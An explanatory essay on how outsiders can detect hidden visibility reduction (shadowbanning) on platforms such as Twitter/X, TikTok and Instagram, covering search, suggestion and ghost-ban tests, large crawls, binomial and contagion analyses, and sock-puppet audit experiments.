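# Detecting hidden algorithmic suppression from outside: what user-side evidence can show

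## What hidden suppression is and what outsiders can observe

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) hold far more posts than anyone could read, so software selects and orders what each user sees. Platforms also moderate by deleting posts that break their rules and suspending accounts. They can also take a range of milder measures that leave a post online, where anyone who has its address can open it, but make fewer people come across it. Any such measure is called *visibility reduction*. It lowers a post's *reach*, which is the number of people who see it or the number of views it gets. Reducing reach without hiding the post completely is called *reach throttling*.

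A *shadowban* is a visibility reduction that a company applies to an account or post without telling the author. In *An end to shadow banning?*, the legal scholar Leerssen (2023) recounts that the word once had a narrower meaning on web forums, where a shadowbanned user could keep posting but nobody else saw the posts. It now also covers lower ranking and absence from search. Leerssen finds that in both senses, the affected person cannot detect the sanction. A shadowbanned user does not know whether anything happened, unlike someone whose post has vanished, who knows it is gone and wants to know why.

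There is little serious dispute that companies reduce the visibility of some content. Facebook and Instagram acknowledged in 2018 that they do this to "borderline" content, and YouTube, Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok later announced similar policies, according to Inforrm (2022), the blog of the International Forum for Responsible Media. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) describes platforms using such techniques for nearly all the traditional concerns of their safety teams. Companies have reasons to keep these reductions secret. Leerssen observes that notices cost money and are hard to word, and that a spammer who learns of a sanction may open a new account or probe the system until posts get through. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* (Nicholas, 2022) reports that Meta holds a patent, filed in 2011 and granted in 2015, for displaying a blocked comment to the person who wrote it so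 that they do not notice the block. It also includes the company's reply that its patents do not necessarily cover the technology in its products. Whether a company cut the reach of a particular account, and why, remains open.

Companies that offer AI models over the internet can similarly replace a model but keep its name, or weaken its answers on some topics, without announcing the change. Outsiders can again see the outputs but not the records behind them.

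### The forms it takes

The plainest form of hidden suppression is absence from search. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) describes a search ban on Twitter, under which an account does not appear even when someone types its exact name. The paper distinguishes this from a suggestion ban, under which the account is missing from the names Twitter proposes while a user types a search or a mention. People who already know the account can still find it under a suggestion ban, but others won't come across it through those suggestions. *Shadow banning*, a study of Latin American cases by Martínez Elebi and Cortés Roshdestvensky, adds removal from lists such as "People you may know". Similarly, a post may never appear on the page for a hashtag its author used.

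Platforms can hide replies to different degrees. In the mildest form, Twitter has moved some replies to the bottom of a thread, behind a "show more replies" button. A harsher form, which Le Merrer and colleagues call a ghost ban, replaces the tweet with a notice that it is unavailable. In the harshest form, described in *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the comment looks normal to its author, but no one else can see it.

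Exclusion from recommendations leaves a post searchable but keeps it out of the feeds that show posts from strangers. The effect on audience size depends on the platform. On TikTok, where most views come through the For You recommendation feed, an author can lose most of their audience. A platform can also delay outside links by routing clicks through its own server and holding the reader there for a few seconds before the page opens. The post keeps its place and its view count, but the linked site loses visitors because some readers give up.

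Lower ranking is the hardest form to define, since every feed places some posts below others. Leerssen distinguishes demotion from ordinary ranking by when the score changes. A typical system first gives each post a relevance score based on predicted engagement, and a demotion is a later adjustment to that score. Suppose a post scores 0.8, and the system halves the score to 0.4 because a classifier has flagged the text. That post has been demoted, while a post that scored 0.4 from the start because the system predicted few likes has not. The company can tell the two cases apart, but an outsider sees both posts at the same place in the feed.

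### Who can see what

Authors have trouble noticing hidden suppression because their own posts look normal to them and, Leerssen writes, most platforms give them little more than total counts of views and reactions. They can detect a full takedown even when a company tries to disguise it, because all engagement stops and they can log out or ask a friend to check whether the post is visible. A partial cut is harder to detect because some engagement continues, and engagement goes up and down anyway.

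A viewer cannot tell from a feed what is missing from it. If a follower has not seen an author's posts for a month, the platform may have demoted them, or the follower may have stopped clicking on them. A viewer can, however, search for the author's name, or open a thread and check whether the author's reply is there.

An unrelated observer, with a new account or none, can make the same checks across thousands of accounts and record public counters such as views and likes. This works well for detecting content that is missing for everyone, but poorly for personalised feeds, which the observer never sees. Leerssen adds that a company could in theory hide an item from only some audiences, or demote it gradually so that no sharp drop appears.

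The rest is in the company's records: which posts the system considered for a given feed, what score each received, whether anything adjusted the score, what label the account carried, and who or what applied it. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) point out in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* that a view count mixes the platform's distribution with the audience's behaviour, and that only the platform's logs could separate the two. Access to such records can change a dispute, as it did at YouTube. Until 2018, creators usually could not tell which of their videos the company had cut off from advertising revenue. When YouTube began to display each video's status, creators quickly found decisions they considered inconsistent and discriminatory.

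### Four explanations for a fall in reach

Mara, a hypothetical creator, posts short videos about rent disputes in her city, each with a link to a tenants' petition. A new video normally appears in about 40,000 people's feeds, and a quarter of them watch it, for about 10,000 views. One month, her videos start getting 5,000 views each. At least four kinds of cause could explain the drop.

*Targeted suppression* is a reduction that a company applies because of who the author is, what they say or where a link leads. Perhaps Mara's videos attack a large advertiser, and someone has marked her account for lower ranking. Her videos now appear in 20,000 people's feeds, a quarter of those people watch, and she gets 5,000 views.

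A *general rule with uneven effect* mentions no group or view but reduces some authors' reach more than others'. The platform may rank every post with an outside link lower to keep people on the site. All of Mara's videos carry a link, so she drops to 20,000 feeds and 5,000 views, while creators who never link are unaffected.

A *technical fault* could have the same effect. Suppose an update breaks the index behind the hashtag pages for some accounts, including Mara's. If half of her audience used to find her through those pages, she again gets 5,000 views.

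The remaining possibility is *ordinary change* in the audience, the competition or luck. An election may have filled the feeds with rival videos, so that Mara's appear half as often. Or the platform may still offer each video to 40,000 people, but only an eighth of them now watch because they have heard enough about rent. Luck may also have raised her earlier average. If that average of 10,000 came from nine videos with 5,000 views each and one with 55,000, her usual view count hasn't fallen. Mara could rule this out by checking the views for each video. She can't rule out the other explanations this way, because her screen shows 5,000 views in every case.

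A count of how many feeds each video appeared in would separate a loss of audience interest from the other causes, but it would not distinguish a sanction from a link rule, a broken index or an election. Even a loss of interest would soon look like the other causes, because a system that learns from behaviour offers a video to fewer people once fewer of them watch it.

People who post tend to suspect targeting, while companies, according to Inforrm, have blamed glitches, unengaging content and chance. When Twitter answered complaints in July 2018, it acknowledged some problems and presented them as bugs. The causes can overlap, and targeting is harder to separate from a general rule than the definitions suggest. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Staff found that they could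 favour the company's own flights by choosing seemingly general ranking criteria, such as connecting points and nonstop service, that those flights happened to meet. Travel agents and competitors noticed the result on their own screens, where the top listing was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives, but it took government investigations and testimony from the company's president to establish the purpose.

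### How users diagnose themselves

The best figures on how ordinary users come to believe they have been shadowbanned are from a US survey that Nicholas ran for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, and published in 2022. Of 1,006 social media users, 9.2% believed that a platform had shadowbanned them. Of this group, 44% said they first realised or suspected it because their engagement dropped, and 42% because their profile or posts did not appear when they looked from another account.

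The two percentages describe how people came to believe they had been shadowbanned, not how many of them were right. The questionnaire released by CDT (2022) limited the question to people who believed a platform had shadowbanned them within the past year. Respondents could qualify whether they "have known" that a platform was blocking their posts or only "had a feeling" that it was. They could choose up to two answers, so the groups can overlap.

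Checking from a second account is a small experiment, and it gives much stronger evidence than noticing a fall in engagement. A fall in engagement, as in Mara's case, fits all four explanations. If the profile doesn't appear when searched for from a second account, the cause is something other than a bored audience, though it could still be a fault or a general rule. The check is weaker for feeds, where a second account would see different posts anyway. Some users pool their efforts, testing one another's suspicions and reporting back. University of Michigan researchers call this "collaborative algorithm investigation", according to the university's *Shadowbanning: Some Marginalized Social Media Users Believe Their Content Suppressed*.

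Users have less evidence for their beliefs about motive. Thakur, CDT's research director, reported in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that 39% of those who believed they had been shadowbanned attributed it to their political views and 29% to their positions on social issues. Users could not confirm either explanation by checking what a second account displays.

*The shadow banning controversy* (Savolainen, 2022) studies users' online discussions of shadow banning and treats their beliefs as "algorithmic folklore", meaning beliefs and stories about moderation that people pass on informally and that may conflict with official accounts. Savolainen calls shadow banning a "potentially non-existing" form of moderation. But in her dissertation, *Who is the algorithm?* (2023), she argues that users' experiences arise from real structures and can reveal something of how platforms govern, even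 though their beliefs should not be taken at face value. The users she studied disagreed about what shadow banning meant and whether it existed. In her view, researchers also have difficulty proving it, because nobody outside the platform has a clear baseline for how a given post should have performed.

*Shadowbanning is not a thing* (Cotter, 2021), which takes its title from a statement by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, draws on 17 interviews with Instagram influencers and on their online discussions. Cotter finds that because people assume a platform must know its own algorithms best, the platform can make users doubt things they have good grounds to believe. She calls this "black box gaslighting." Criticism then fails because the critic seems ignorant, even if the critic is right.

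Cotter's interviews with 17 people can show how a denial affects someone's confidence, but not that Instagram suppressed anyone's posts. Her argument requires only that the denials be less informative than they sound, and their wording supports this. Twitter's 2018 denial defined shadow banning as "deliberately making someone's content undiscoverable to everyone except the person ...". A company could truthfully deny doing this while ranking an account at the bottom of every feed. Readers learn little from such denials, some of which later disclosures tested, unless they know what the company means by "shadow banning".

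The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate what a user observes from what she infers. Mara knows that her views halved, and she is right that platforms demote posts without notice. A flat denial gives her no reason to give up either belief. But she is inferring that somebody demoted her in particular, and did so because of the petition. Savolainen's caution applies to that inference, because Mara has nothing to compare her 5,000 views with.

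### Methods for looking in from outside

Researchers have tried to supply the missing comparison, and most of their methods appear in the taxonomy that Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014. Their model was the audit study, which US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known job-market version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés, some under the name Emily and others under Lakisha, and count the replies. They assign the names at random, so a consistent difference in replies must come from the name.

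Sandvig and colleagues described five ways of carrying the idea over to platforms:

- A code audit examines the ranking software itself, if the company discloses it or a law compels it to.
- A noninvasive user audit collects information about what people encountered in their normal use of a platform, through questions or through records that they agree to share.
- A scraping audit uses a script to send a platform repeated requests and store the results, such as search pages or public view counts.
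- A sock puppet audit uses accounts that the auditors create and operate, so that they can vary one feature and hold the others fixed.
- A crowdsourced audit recruits real people to carry out set tasks on the platform and pass on what they see.

All except the code audit are *black-box audits*, which test a system using only its inputs and outputs. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that the code would settle much. No company's software contains an explicit instruction to discriminate against users who are not white, and a ranking formula's effects depend on the personal data that go into it. Expert programmers publicly disagreed about what the published part of Reddit's ranking code did.

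The black-box designs differ most in how well they can establish a cause. Auditors who run sock puppets or give testers set tasks can randomly assign the feature they suspect, as with the names on the résumés. Scraping and noninvasive audits record what happened to accounts that already differ in audience, language and habits, and any of those differences may explain a gap. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) stress in a later survey, also called *Auditing Algorithms*, that feeds and search results are dynamic and short-lived, so every design measures something that keeps changing.

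Sandvig and colleagues considered crowdsourcing the most promising of the five, partly because fake accounts and scraping carried legal risks. They had less confidence in asking users what a platform had done to them, noting that self-reports in other survey research had differed from measured behaviour at error rates as high as 50%. To address this, they suggested using screenshots, saved pages and browser plug-ins. Researchers now call such records, when gathered from volunteers, *crowdsourced logs*.

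## Testing whether an account or post is visible to others

The simplest way to detect hidden suppression is to look for the content and see whether it appears. This avoids the problem of the missing baseline that Savolainen pointed to. No outsider can say how many views Mara's videos should get, but anyone who searches for an account's exact name should find it, and if they don't, something is wrong.

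Reporters at Vice News ran such a test on Twitter in July 2018. According to PolitiFact, they compared prominent Republicans with Democrats and found Republican names missing from the search box's drop-down suggestions. The names were back by the next day. Engadget's *Twitter again says it doesn't 'shadow ban'* (2018) quotes Twitter's explanation that the problem had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts, including those of some Democratic politicians, and that most of the accounts had nothing to do with politics. The reporters were right about the names they tried, but to find out who else was missing, someone would have had to run the same check on thousands of accounts.

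### The shadowban.eu tests

Shadowban.eu was a website that automated the check. A visitor entered a Twitter handle, and the site's program looked for the account as a stranger would. Suppose Mara also tweets, under the handle @mara_rents. The program first has to make sure that there is something to find. The site's code survives in a copy described in Steve-0628, in *Twitter Shadowban Tests*, and it has separate responses for handles that do not exist, for protected accounts (whose tweets only approved followers can read) and for accounts without tweets. An empty search page would mean nothing in any of those cases. If Mara's account passes, the tests proceed as follows:

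1. For the suggestion ban, the program sends Twitter the text "@mara_rents", as if someone were typing it into the search box, and reads the list of accounts that Twitter proposes. If hers is not on the list, she has a suggestion ban.
2. For the search ban, it runs a search restricted to tweets from her account. She has public tweets, so at least some should come back. If none do, she has a search ban.
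3. For the ghost ban, it picks a reply that she wrote to someone else's tweet, opens that conversation and looks for the reply. If the reply is missing, or a notice of unavailability stands in its place, she has a ghost ban.

The site also had a fourth test, for replies that Twitter had moved behind the "show more replies" button. *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021) calls this restriction a reply deboost.

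The result of a visibility test depends on who does the looking. According to Screenshot's *Twitter shadowban* (2020), a suggestion ban shows up in a logged-out search, but Twitter seemed to consider how closely the searcher was tied to the account, so a close contact might still get the suggestion. Twitter also did not hide replies from people who followed their author. If a user asks a friend who follows them to check, the friend may therefore see everything as normal while strangers, the audience the user would lose, see nothing.

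### What a positive result establishes

Le Merrer and colleagues argue that these tests produce no false positives but may undercount bans. If a stranger cannot find an account by its exact name, the account is less visible than it should be, whatever the reason. Twitter's own response supports this standard. In a 2018 statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Twitter Responds to Claims of 'Shadow Banning'*, the company described the failure to suggest accounts "even when people were searching for their specific name" as an issue it had resolved, and did not defend it as ordinary ranking.

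The argument assumes that the request worked. If Twitter's server times out, or gives a logged-out visitor only part of the results, the program receives the same empty page that a ban would produce. Tweet Archivist, a vendor's guide to such tests, warns that logged-out access can be blocked or incomplete, and that finding a post at its direct address but not in search shows only that the two observations differ. An auditor can catch most of these failures by repeating the test and by running it on an unrelated account in the same minute. If that account is missing too, the problem is with the request.

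A confirmed positive result shows that strangers could not find the account, or its replies, at the time of the test. It rules out a bored audience, one of the four explanations for Mara's loss of views, because boredom does not remove an account from search. Targeted suppression, a general rule and a technical fault all remain possible.

When an account is found to be hidden, people find it hard not to infer a motive, particularly if the timing looks suspicious. In late October 2023, a Daily Dot reporter posted a thread noting that the gunman in a mass shooting in Maine had liked posts by Elon Musk, the owner of X. A follower then told the reporter that the account was not showing up in search, and a testing website reported a search ban. The ban is well supported because the follower and the website found it separately. The suggested motive rests only on the order of events, which is weak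 evidence because the reporter had made several other posts critical of Musk around the same time, so almost any ban on the account would have come soon after a post he might dislike.

Negative results are weaker evidence. The program checks only for restrictions that somebody wrote a test for. It would miss Twitter ranking Mara's tweets at the bottom of every home feed, delaying the links in them, or using a restriction that no outsider had identified. Bans also expire, so an account can pass the test a day after its ban ended. Screenshot describes search and ghost bans as temporary for active accounts, and Kolbassen (2026), in *How to Tell if You're Shadowbanned on Twitter/X*, puts the usual duration at two to seven days, though he writes for a company that offers its own checker. For both reasons, a ban rate that researchers measure this way is best read as a minimum.

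### A crawl of 2.5 million profiles

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan applied the suggestion, search and ghost tests to more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020. They began with four populations: random accounts, famous people, bots, and deputies of the French National Assembly. They then collected and tested the accounts connected to each starting account by interactions on Twitter. This gave them many small networks in which they knew which accounts were banned and which had interacted with each other.

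The ban rate was lowest in the networks around the French deputies, at 0.50%, and highest in those around the random accounts, at 2.34%. Both figures cover every account in the networks, not only the deputies or the random accounts themselves. The random starting accounts all dated from before late 2015, although the accounts around them could be newer. If Twitter restricted young accounts more often, as later work suggests, a sample that started from accounts of every age might have produced a higher rate.

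A nearly fivefold difference between populations is already evidence against the idea that bans are random. Le Merrer and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples, to predict from a profile's features whether the account was banned. It was right 80.6% of the time. A program that labeled every account "not banned" would be right about more than 97% of the accounts in the crawl, so the 80.6% figure is informative only if the sample held similar numbers of banned and unbanned accounts. In that case, guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and the classifier's result would mean that banned profiles differ from the rest in ways an outsider can see.

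The classifier would still be of little use to someone like Mara. Suppose it is right about 80.6% of banned accounts and 80.6% of unbanned ones, and it is run on 10,000 accounts, of which 234 are banned. It will correctly flag about 189 of the banned accounts, but it will also flag about 1,890 of the 9,766 unbanned ones, so only about one in eleven flagged accounts is really banned. The finding is evidence that bans are more common among certain kinds of profile, but anyone who wants to know whether a particular account is banned has to test that account directly.

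### Could the bans have been a bug?

Twitter had attributed some restrictions to bugs, and Le Merrer and colleagues turned this explanation into a testable hypothesis. If a bug is unrelated to who the user is, it should affect every account with the same probability, whether or not it affects the account's neighbours. They set that probability at 2.34%, the rate in the random population.

Under this hypothesis, the number of banned accounts in a network follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For a network of n accounts, each banned with probability p, the probability of finding exactly k bans is

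P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

The expected number of banned accounts in a network is n × p, where n is the number of accounts and p is the probability that any one of them is banned. A network of 703 accounts should have 703 × 0.0234, or about 16, banned accounts. The standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around that number, is the square root of n × p × (1 − p), in this case 4. Nearly all networks of this size should have between 4 and 29 banned accounts.

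Bans on Twitter in April 2020 did not fall uniformly. In the most extreme network of the crawl, 45.4% of the accounts were banned, which would be 319 of 703 accounts. Under the binomial formula, the probability of 319 or more bans where 16 are expected is smaller than one in 10^300. The researchers examined many networks, which makes it more likely that one would look odd by chance, but a few thousand networks raise the probability only a few thousandfold, so it remains negligible.

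The binomial test excludes a bug that strikes every user with equal probability, but few real software faults do that, and the one Twitter described in 2018 certainly did not. According to the statement in Engadget, the Republican politicians disappeared from the suggestions mainly because of how other people interacted with their accounts. Groups of users who coordinate to boost one another had engaged with the politicians, and this behaviour, combined with the way Twitter had built its suggestions, removed the names. A bug of that sort would produce clusters of missing accounts, so the test does not exclude it.

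MarTech's *Twitter shares how it ranks search results* reports that Twitter said it had fixed the 2018 fault the same day, so that fault is unlikely to have caused what the crawl found, though a later one of the same type could have. The dispute also depends partly on what "bug" means. Gizmodo observed at the time that Twitter had not said whether the omissions came from a coding error or from an intentional feature deployed badly, either of which would leave the same names missing from the same lists.

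### Contagion, similarity and faulty filters

As an alternative to the uniform bug, Le Merrer and colleagues used an epidemic model. Each account starts out banned with a probability of 0.015. A banned account can then pass its ban to each account it interacts with, with a probability of 0.0955. An account with no banned neighbours keeps its initial risk of 1.5%. An account that starts with one banned neighbour must avoid both the initial ban and the infection, so its risk after one round of spreading is 1 − (0.985 × 0.9045), or about 11%. With two such neighbours, the risk is about 19%. Bans in this model cluster in some parts of the network and are rare in others.

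In the crawl, 9.3% of the accounts next to a banned one were banned themselves, about four times the baseline rate of 2.34%. Le Merrer and colleagues concluded that interaction patterns are a good indicator of where groups of banned users are.

There is some independent reason to think that Twitter made accounts less visible because of the other accounts connected to them. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* points out that in 2018 Twitter acknowledged using "how other accounts interact with you" and "who follows you" to guess whether someone was taking part in healthy conversation, and that it made content from people who failed this test less visible. However, the essay also warns that confounders might explain the fourfold difference, and two of them could do so without suppression spreading from one account to another.

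The first explanation is similarity. People interact with others who resemble them, so a rule that judges each account only on its own behaviour will restrict groups of similar accounts together. For example, 700 users might follow one another in bulk to raise their follower counts. If a filter against rapid following restricted 45% of them, each for that user's own behaviour, the crawl would find a network with a ban rate of 45%, even though the filter used no data on who interacts with whom. The classifier's success makes this explanation more plausible, because it implies that banned accounts share features.

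A faulty spam filter would also produce clusters of restricted accounts. Suppose Twitter meant to restrict spammers, but its filter wrongly flagged a harmless habit, such as posting the same petition link many times in a day. Tenants' groups that campaign together share this habit and talk to one another, so the error would affect their whole network. This bug would look like political suppression to the campaigners, and like restrictions spreading between connected accounts to an outsider with a crawler.

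A single crawl cannot separate these mechanisms, because it records which accounts are banned but not the order of the bans. Researchers who tested the same networks every day could check whether a ban on one account raises the risk for its neighbours in the following days. They could also compare accounts that have similar habits but differ in whether they interact with banned accounts. Even if both checks supported contagion, they would show how restrictions spread through the network but not the purpose of the rule behind them.

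### Repeated tests of American accounts

Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, did retest the same accounts, though at longer intervals. They analyzed about 25,000 American accounts from a stratified random sample, which draws separately from different parts of the population. A later poster by the same group, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* (Jaidka, Churina and colleagues), reports that the researchers sampled 30 users from each of 1,607 US counties and submitted the users' names to shadowban.eu for all four tests. They ran five rounds in June and July 2020 and a sixth in June 2021. The first four rounds covered about 10,000 users and the last two about 50,000.

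Bans were rare in the 2021 conference version, where Jaidka and colleagues found at least one ban on 6.2% of 41,092 accounts over the whole period. This is compatible with the 2.34% from the French crawl, which was a snapshot, used three tests instead of four and covered a different population. The share of accounts banned at least once also depends on how often researchers check and how quickly bans turn over. If 2% of accounts are banned at any moment, researchers who check six times will find 2% if the same accounts stay banned, but about 11% if a new random 2% is banned each time. The researchers checked most accounts in this sample only in the last two rounds, nearly eleven months apart, so they would have missed almost every ban that lasted a few days in between.

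Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be banned, and verified accounts were less likely. According to a summary of the published paper, older accounts were also less affected. The results for content mainly concern the fourth test. Twitter was more likely to push replies down the thread if their authors posted offensive tweets or tweets about either left-wing or right-wing political topics.

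The four restrictions affected different kinds of accounts. In the 2021 version, accounts with higher bot scores had more suggestion, search and ghost bans but slightly fewer demoted replies. Accounts that tweeted about politics had more demoted replies and fewer suggestion bans. Twitter may have been running several systems with different purposes, which a single overall ban rate would obscure. The 2021 results on incivility are less reliable, because the text lists it among the predictors of a ban while the table shows uncivil accounts with fewer search and ghost bans. The 2023 finding, which covers only replies, is safer to use.

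The public dispute began over whether Twitter restricted conservatives more than others. Jaidka and colleagues found little evidence of this in the 2021 version, after controlling for incivility, bot-like behaviour and the size of an account's network. This is better evidence than the handful of names in the Vice News test because it comes from a broad sample of ordinary users. But it only addresses whether Twitter treated right-wing accounts differently from other accounts that were equally rude, bot-like and connected. A general rule with uneven effects can pass this kind of test. For example, if Twitter's filter wrongly classed some idiom of conservative users as abuse, and the researchers' language software made the same mistake, the statistical control would remove the disparity those users were complaining about.

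Hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM (Black Lives Matter) were also associated with bans in 2020 but not in 2021, according to the poster. The 2021 round took place in June, Pride month, so the season cannot explain the change for #Pride. Twitter may have changed its rules or corrected an error, or the people who used the hashtags in 2020 may have behaved differently in other respects. Whatever the reason, a finding about which topics a platform restricts can be out of date within a year.

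The two research groups also used the same set of tests. Both found, for instance, that detectable bans are uncommon and concentrated on certain kinds of account. Their agreement makes it less likely that such findings came from an unusual sample or month, but a mistake in the tests could have affected both groups' results.

### Whether the tests still work on X

Both studies describe Twitter before Musk bought it in October 2022 and renamed it X in 2023. Shadowban.eu had shut down by the spring of 2022, but its code was public, so other programmers copied it and ran successor sites. Similar tools were still returning results in October 2023, when the Daily Dot reporter used one. The symptoms also persisted on X, where a writer for UnHerd said readers could see only the first post of his thread, with the words "This Post is unavailable" in place of the others. The ghost-ban test looks for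 this symptom.

Several tools are still running in 2026. SuperX's *Twitter Shadowban Test* loads a profile, fetches its latest posts and checks whether they appear in a search restricted to that account, much as shadowban.eu did. In June, *Shadowban Scanner has been updated to v4.1.1* (2026) announced a new release of a browser extension for the same purpose. Kolbassen thinks outsiders can detect search and suggestion bans more reliably than other kinds.

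The tools run, but it is less clear that their results are right. The main obstacle is that X now generally requires visitors to log in, as Neil Patel's marketing blog notes, while the original suggestion test relied on a logged-out stranger. The blog recommends asking a friend to look instead, but friends may see what strangers do not. SuperX's three verdicts include "Possibly restricted" and "Unable to determine", a sensible change from the yes-or-no answers of 2020. In *Shadowban Scanner for Twitter / X*, the browser extension's developer, ろぼいん, warns of both false positives and false negatives for whole accounts, and claims near-perfect accuracy only for the easier task of detecting sensitivity flags and age restrictions on individual tweets.

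The search test still works for checking a single account on X, as long as the tester searches again after getting an empty page. The most dependable version is manual. The tester logs in from an account with no ties to the author, searches for the exact handle and for posts from it, does the same for a comparable account, and repeats both searches some hours later. Tests for hidden and demoted replies are harder to trust, because what X shows in a thread depends on who is reading it. The ban rates from 2020 and 2021 are not evidence about X today, and a new estimate would require someone to repeat the work at scale. Jaidka's group had a further audit in progress in April 2025. X has since begun to show some users which of their posts carry visibility-limiting labels, according to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026), and outside testers can check their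 results against those labels.

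## Experiments with accounts created by auditors

The visibility tests on Twitter did not show what caused the bans, because the banned accounts differed from the rest in several ways at once. Auditors who use sock-puppet accounts control how the accounts differ.

Auditors post from some of these accounts and check from other accounts whether the posts appear. They use others only for viewing, and record what the platform shows. Posting is the more direct way to look for hidden suppression because the auditors know what they posted and can see what is missing, whereas with viewing alone they can record only the posts the platform showed.

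Suppose auditors want to know whether Mara's platform holds back videos that link to her tenants' petition. They could open 40 accounts, post similar videos about rent from all of them, and randomly choose 20 to add the link. If the platform hides more of the linked videos, the link is the likely reason. The auditors could have another 20 accounts link to a recipe site to test whether any outside link has the same effect. Mara couldn't learn from this experiment whether someone has marked her own account for lower ranking, because the new accounts would not carry the mark.

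### Two identical accounts and the noise floor

Two people who search for the same words at the same moment can get different results even if the search engine treats them alike. Auditors therefore need to know how much results differ between identical accounts before they can interpret a difference between unlike ones. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues measured this in their audits of Google and Bing, reported in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), which extends their 2013 paper.

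To find out whether a search engine used a person's stated gender, for example, auditors created four accounts: one male, one female, one "other", and a second female account set up exactly like the first. Each searched for the same 120 phrases every day for 30 days. Any difference between the two female accounts' results had to be noise, and the size of that difference is the *noise floor*. Gender has a measurable effect only if the male and female accounts' results differ by more than that.

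Hannák and colleagues also removed as much noise as they could. The accounts searched in the same minute, because search indexes change constantly, and contacted the same server, because data centres can hold different versions of the index. They used neighbouring internet addresses so that location would affect them equally. They waited 11 minutes between searches because Google let one search influence the next for about ten minutes. For example, someone who looked up "hawaii" and then the clothing chain Urban Outfitters was shown its shops in Hawaii.

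One of their measures of likeness was the Jaccard index, the number of results two lists share divided by the number of different results across both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two lists of ten that share eight results contain 12 different results, so their Jaccard index is 8/12, or 0.67. If the two identical accounts score 0.67 on average and the male and female accounts score 0.66, gender probably makes no difference. A second measure, Kendall's tau, compares the order of the results and equals 1 when the order is the same. In a pilot on Google, two identical browsers had an average Jaccard index of 0.998 but a tau of only 0.88. They got almost the same pages in a somewhat different order, so an outsider could detect a page's removal from the results much more easily than a drop of one or two places.

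In the main experiments, only an account's login status and internet address changed the results by more than the noise floor. Age, gender, browser and search history did not. Real users' results, however, differed from those of fresh accounts by 11.7% above the noise floor on Google and 15.8% on Bing. On Google, most of that difference came from location, so users in different cities will see differences that have nothing to do with who they are.

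Feeds are much noisier than search results. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky et al., 2025) ran pairs of identical accounts and compared the hashtags on the videos they received. The average similarity was about 10%, whereas an earlier audit by Boeker and Urman measured 35%. In the 2025 audit, similarity among accounts with the same set-up ranged from 2% to 28%. A single control pair is therefore not enough. An auditor who found 28% similarity in one identical pair and 10% in a pair with different set-ups would report a large effect that might be only noise.

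With several accounts in each group, auditors can compare the differences between groups with those inside them. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, trained nine accounts to look left-leaning and eight to look right-leaning, and then opened the comments under 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 US election. The 17 accounts form 136 pairs, of which 72 cross the political divide and 64 do not. For each video, the pairs are ranked from most alike to least alike, and the test statistic is

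R = (r_B − r_W) / [N(N − 1)/4],

where r_B is the average rank of the pairs that cross the divide, r_W is the average rank of the rest, and N is the number of accounts. R is 1 if every pair across the divide differs more than every pair within a group, and about 0 if political leaning makes no difference. To see how large R can get by luck, Yan and Wu shuffled the data 1,000 times and recalculated it each time.

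TikTok showed both groups nearly the same comments. The order was also similar on most videos, but on about a quarter of them it differed clearly more between groups than within them. Without the comparison within each group, auditors could have mistaken ordinary changes in comment order for different treatment based on politics.

### Posting to see what appears

In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) created accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites, then wrote and submitted about 1,200 posts. They randomised whether a post concerned an event with potential for collective action, such as a protest, and whether it supported or criticised the government. Then they checked which posts appeared and stayed up. Posts about collective action were more likely to be censored whichever side they took, while criticising the government did not by itself raise the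 risk. Many sites also held posts for review before publishing them. Because King, Pan and Roberts knew what they had submitted, they could detect posts blocked at this stage, which researchers who collect only published posts cannot see.

Researchers have used accounts they created themselves to study blocked and deleted posts, but the design also works for detecting reduced visibility. After the Israel–Hamas war began in October 2023, hundreds of Instagram users complained that the platform was hiding their posts in support of Palestinians. Reporters at The Markup, a US technology news outlet, tested such complaints in February 2024. *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* gives the full results.

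The reporters created 70 accounts in seven groups of ten. One group did nothing that could break a rule. Others posted comments that looked like spam, insulted people, used hashtags that Instagram had banned, or repeated comments about the war that Instagram had removed from other users as spam. Of the last two groups, one followed Israeli government accounts, Israeli news sources and advocates for the hostages, and the other followed Palestinian journalists in Gaza and advocates of a ceasefire.

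The reporters measured visibility on the page where Instagram collects posts with a given hashtag. They invented a hashtag, #markuptest, so that the page would contain only their own posts. Instagram did not show every post at once, but over three weeks 148 of 152 photos of everyday things like pets and plants appeared at least once, so it was unusual for a photo never to appear.

Nineteen accounts from the two partisan groups then posted photos of tanks, soldiers, guns and bombed buildings, none of which showed blood or casualties. In the first week, only six of the 19 war photos ever appeared, compared with 36 of 38 other photos from the same accounts. An account's age, history or politics therefore cannot explain the gap. By the end of a second round, nine of 29 war photos had been visible at any point, compared with 158 of 172 other posts.

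The Markup summarised this by saying that war photos were 8.5 times more likely to be hidden. That figure is the ratio between the 69% of war photos that never appeared (20 of 29) and the 8.1% of other posts that never appeared (14 of 172). Comparing the posts that did appear, 92% of the others and 31% of the war photos, gives a ratio of only about 3. Both ratios are correct, so readers who compare studies need to check which one each study reports.

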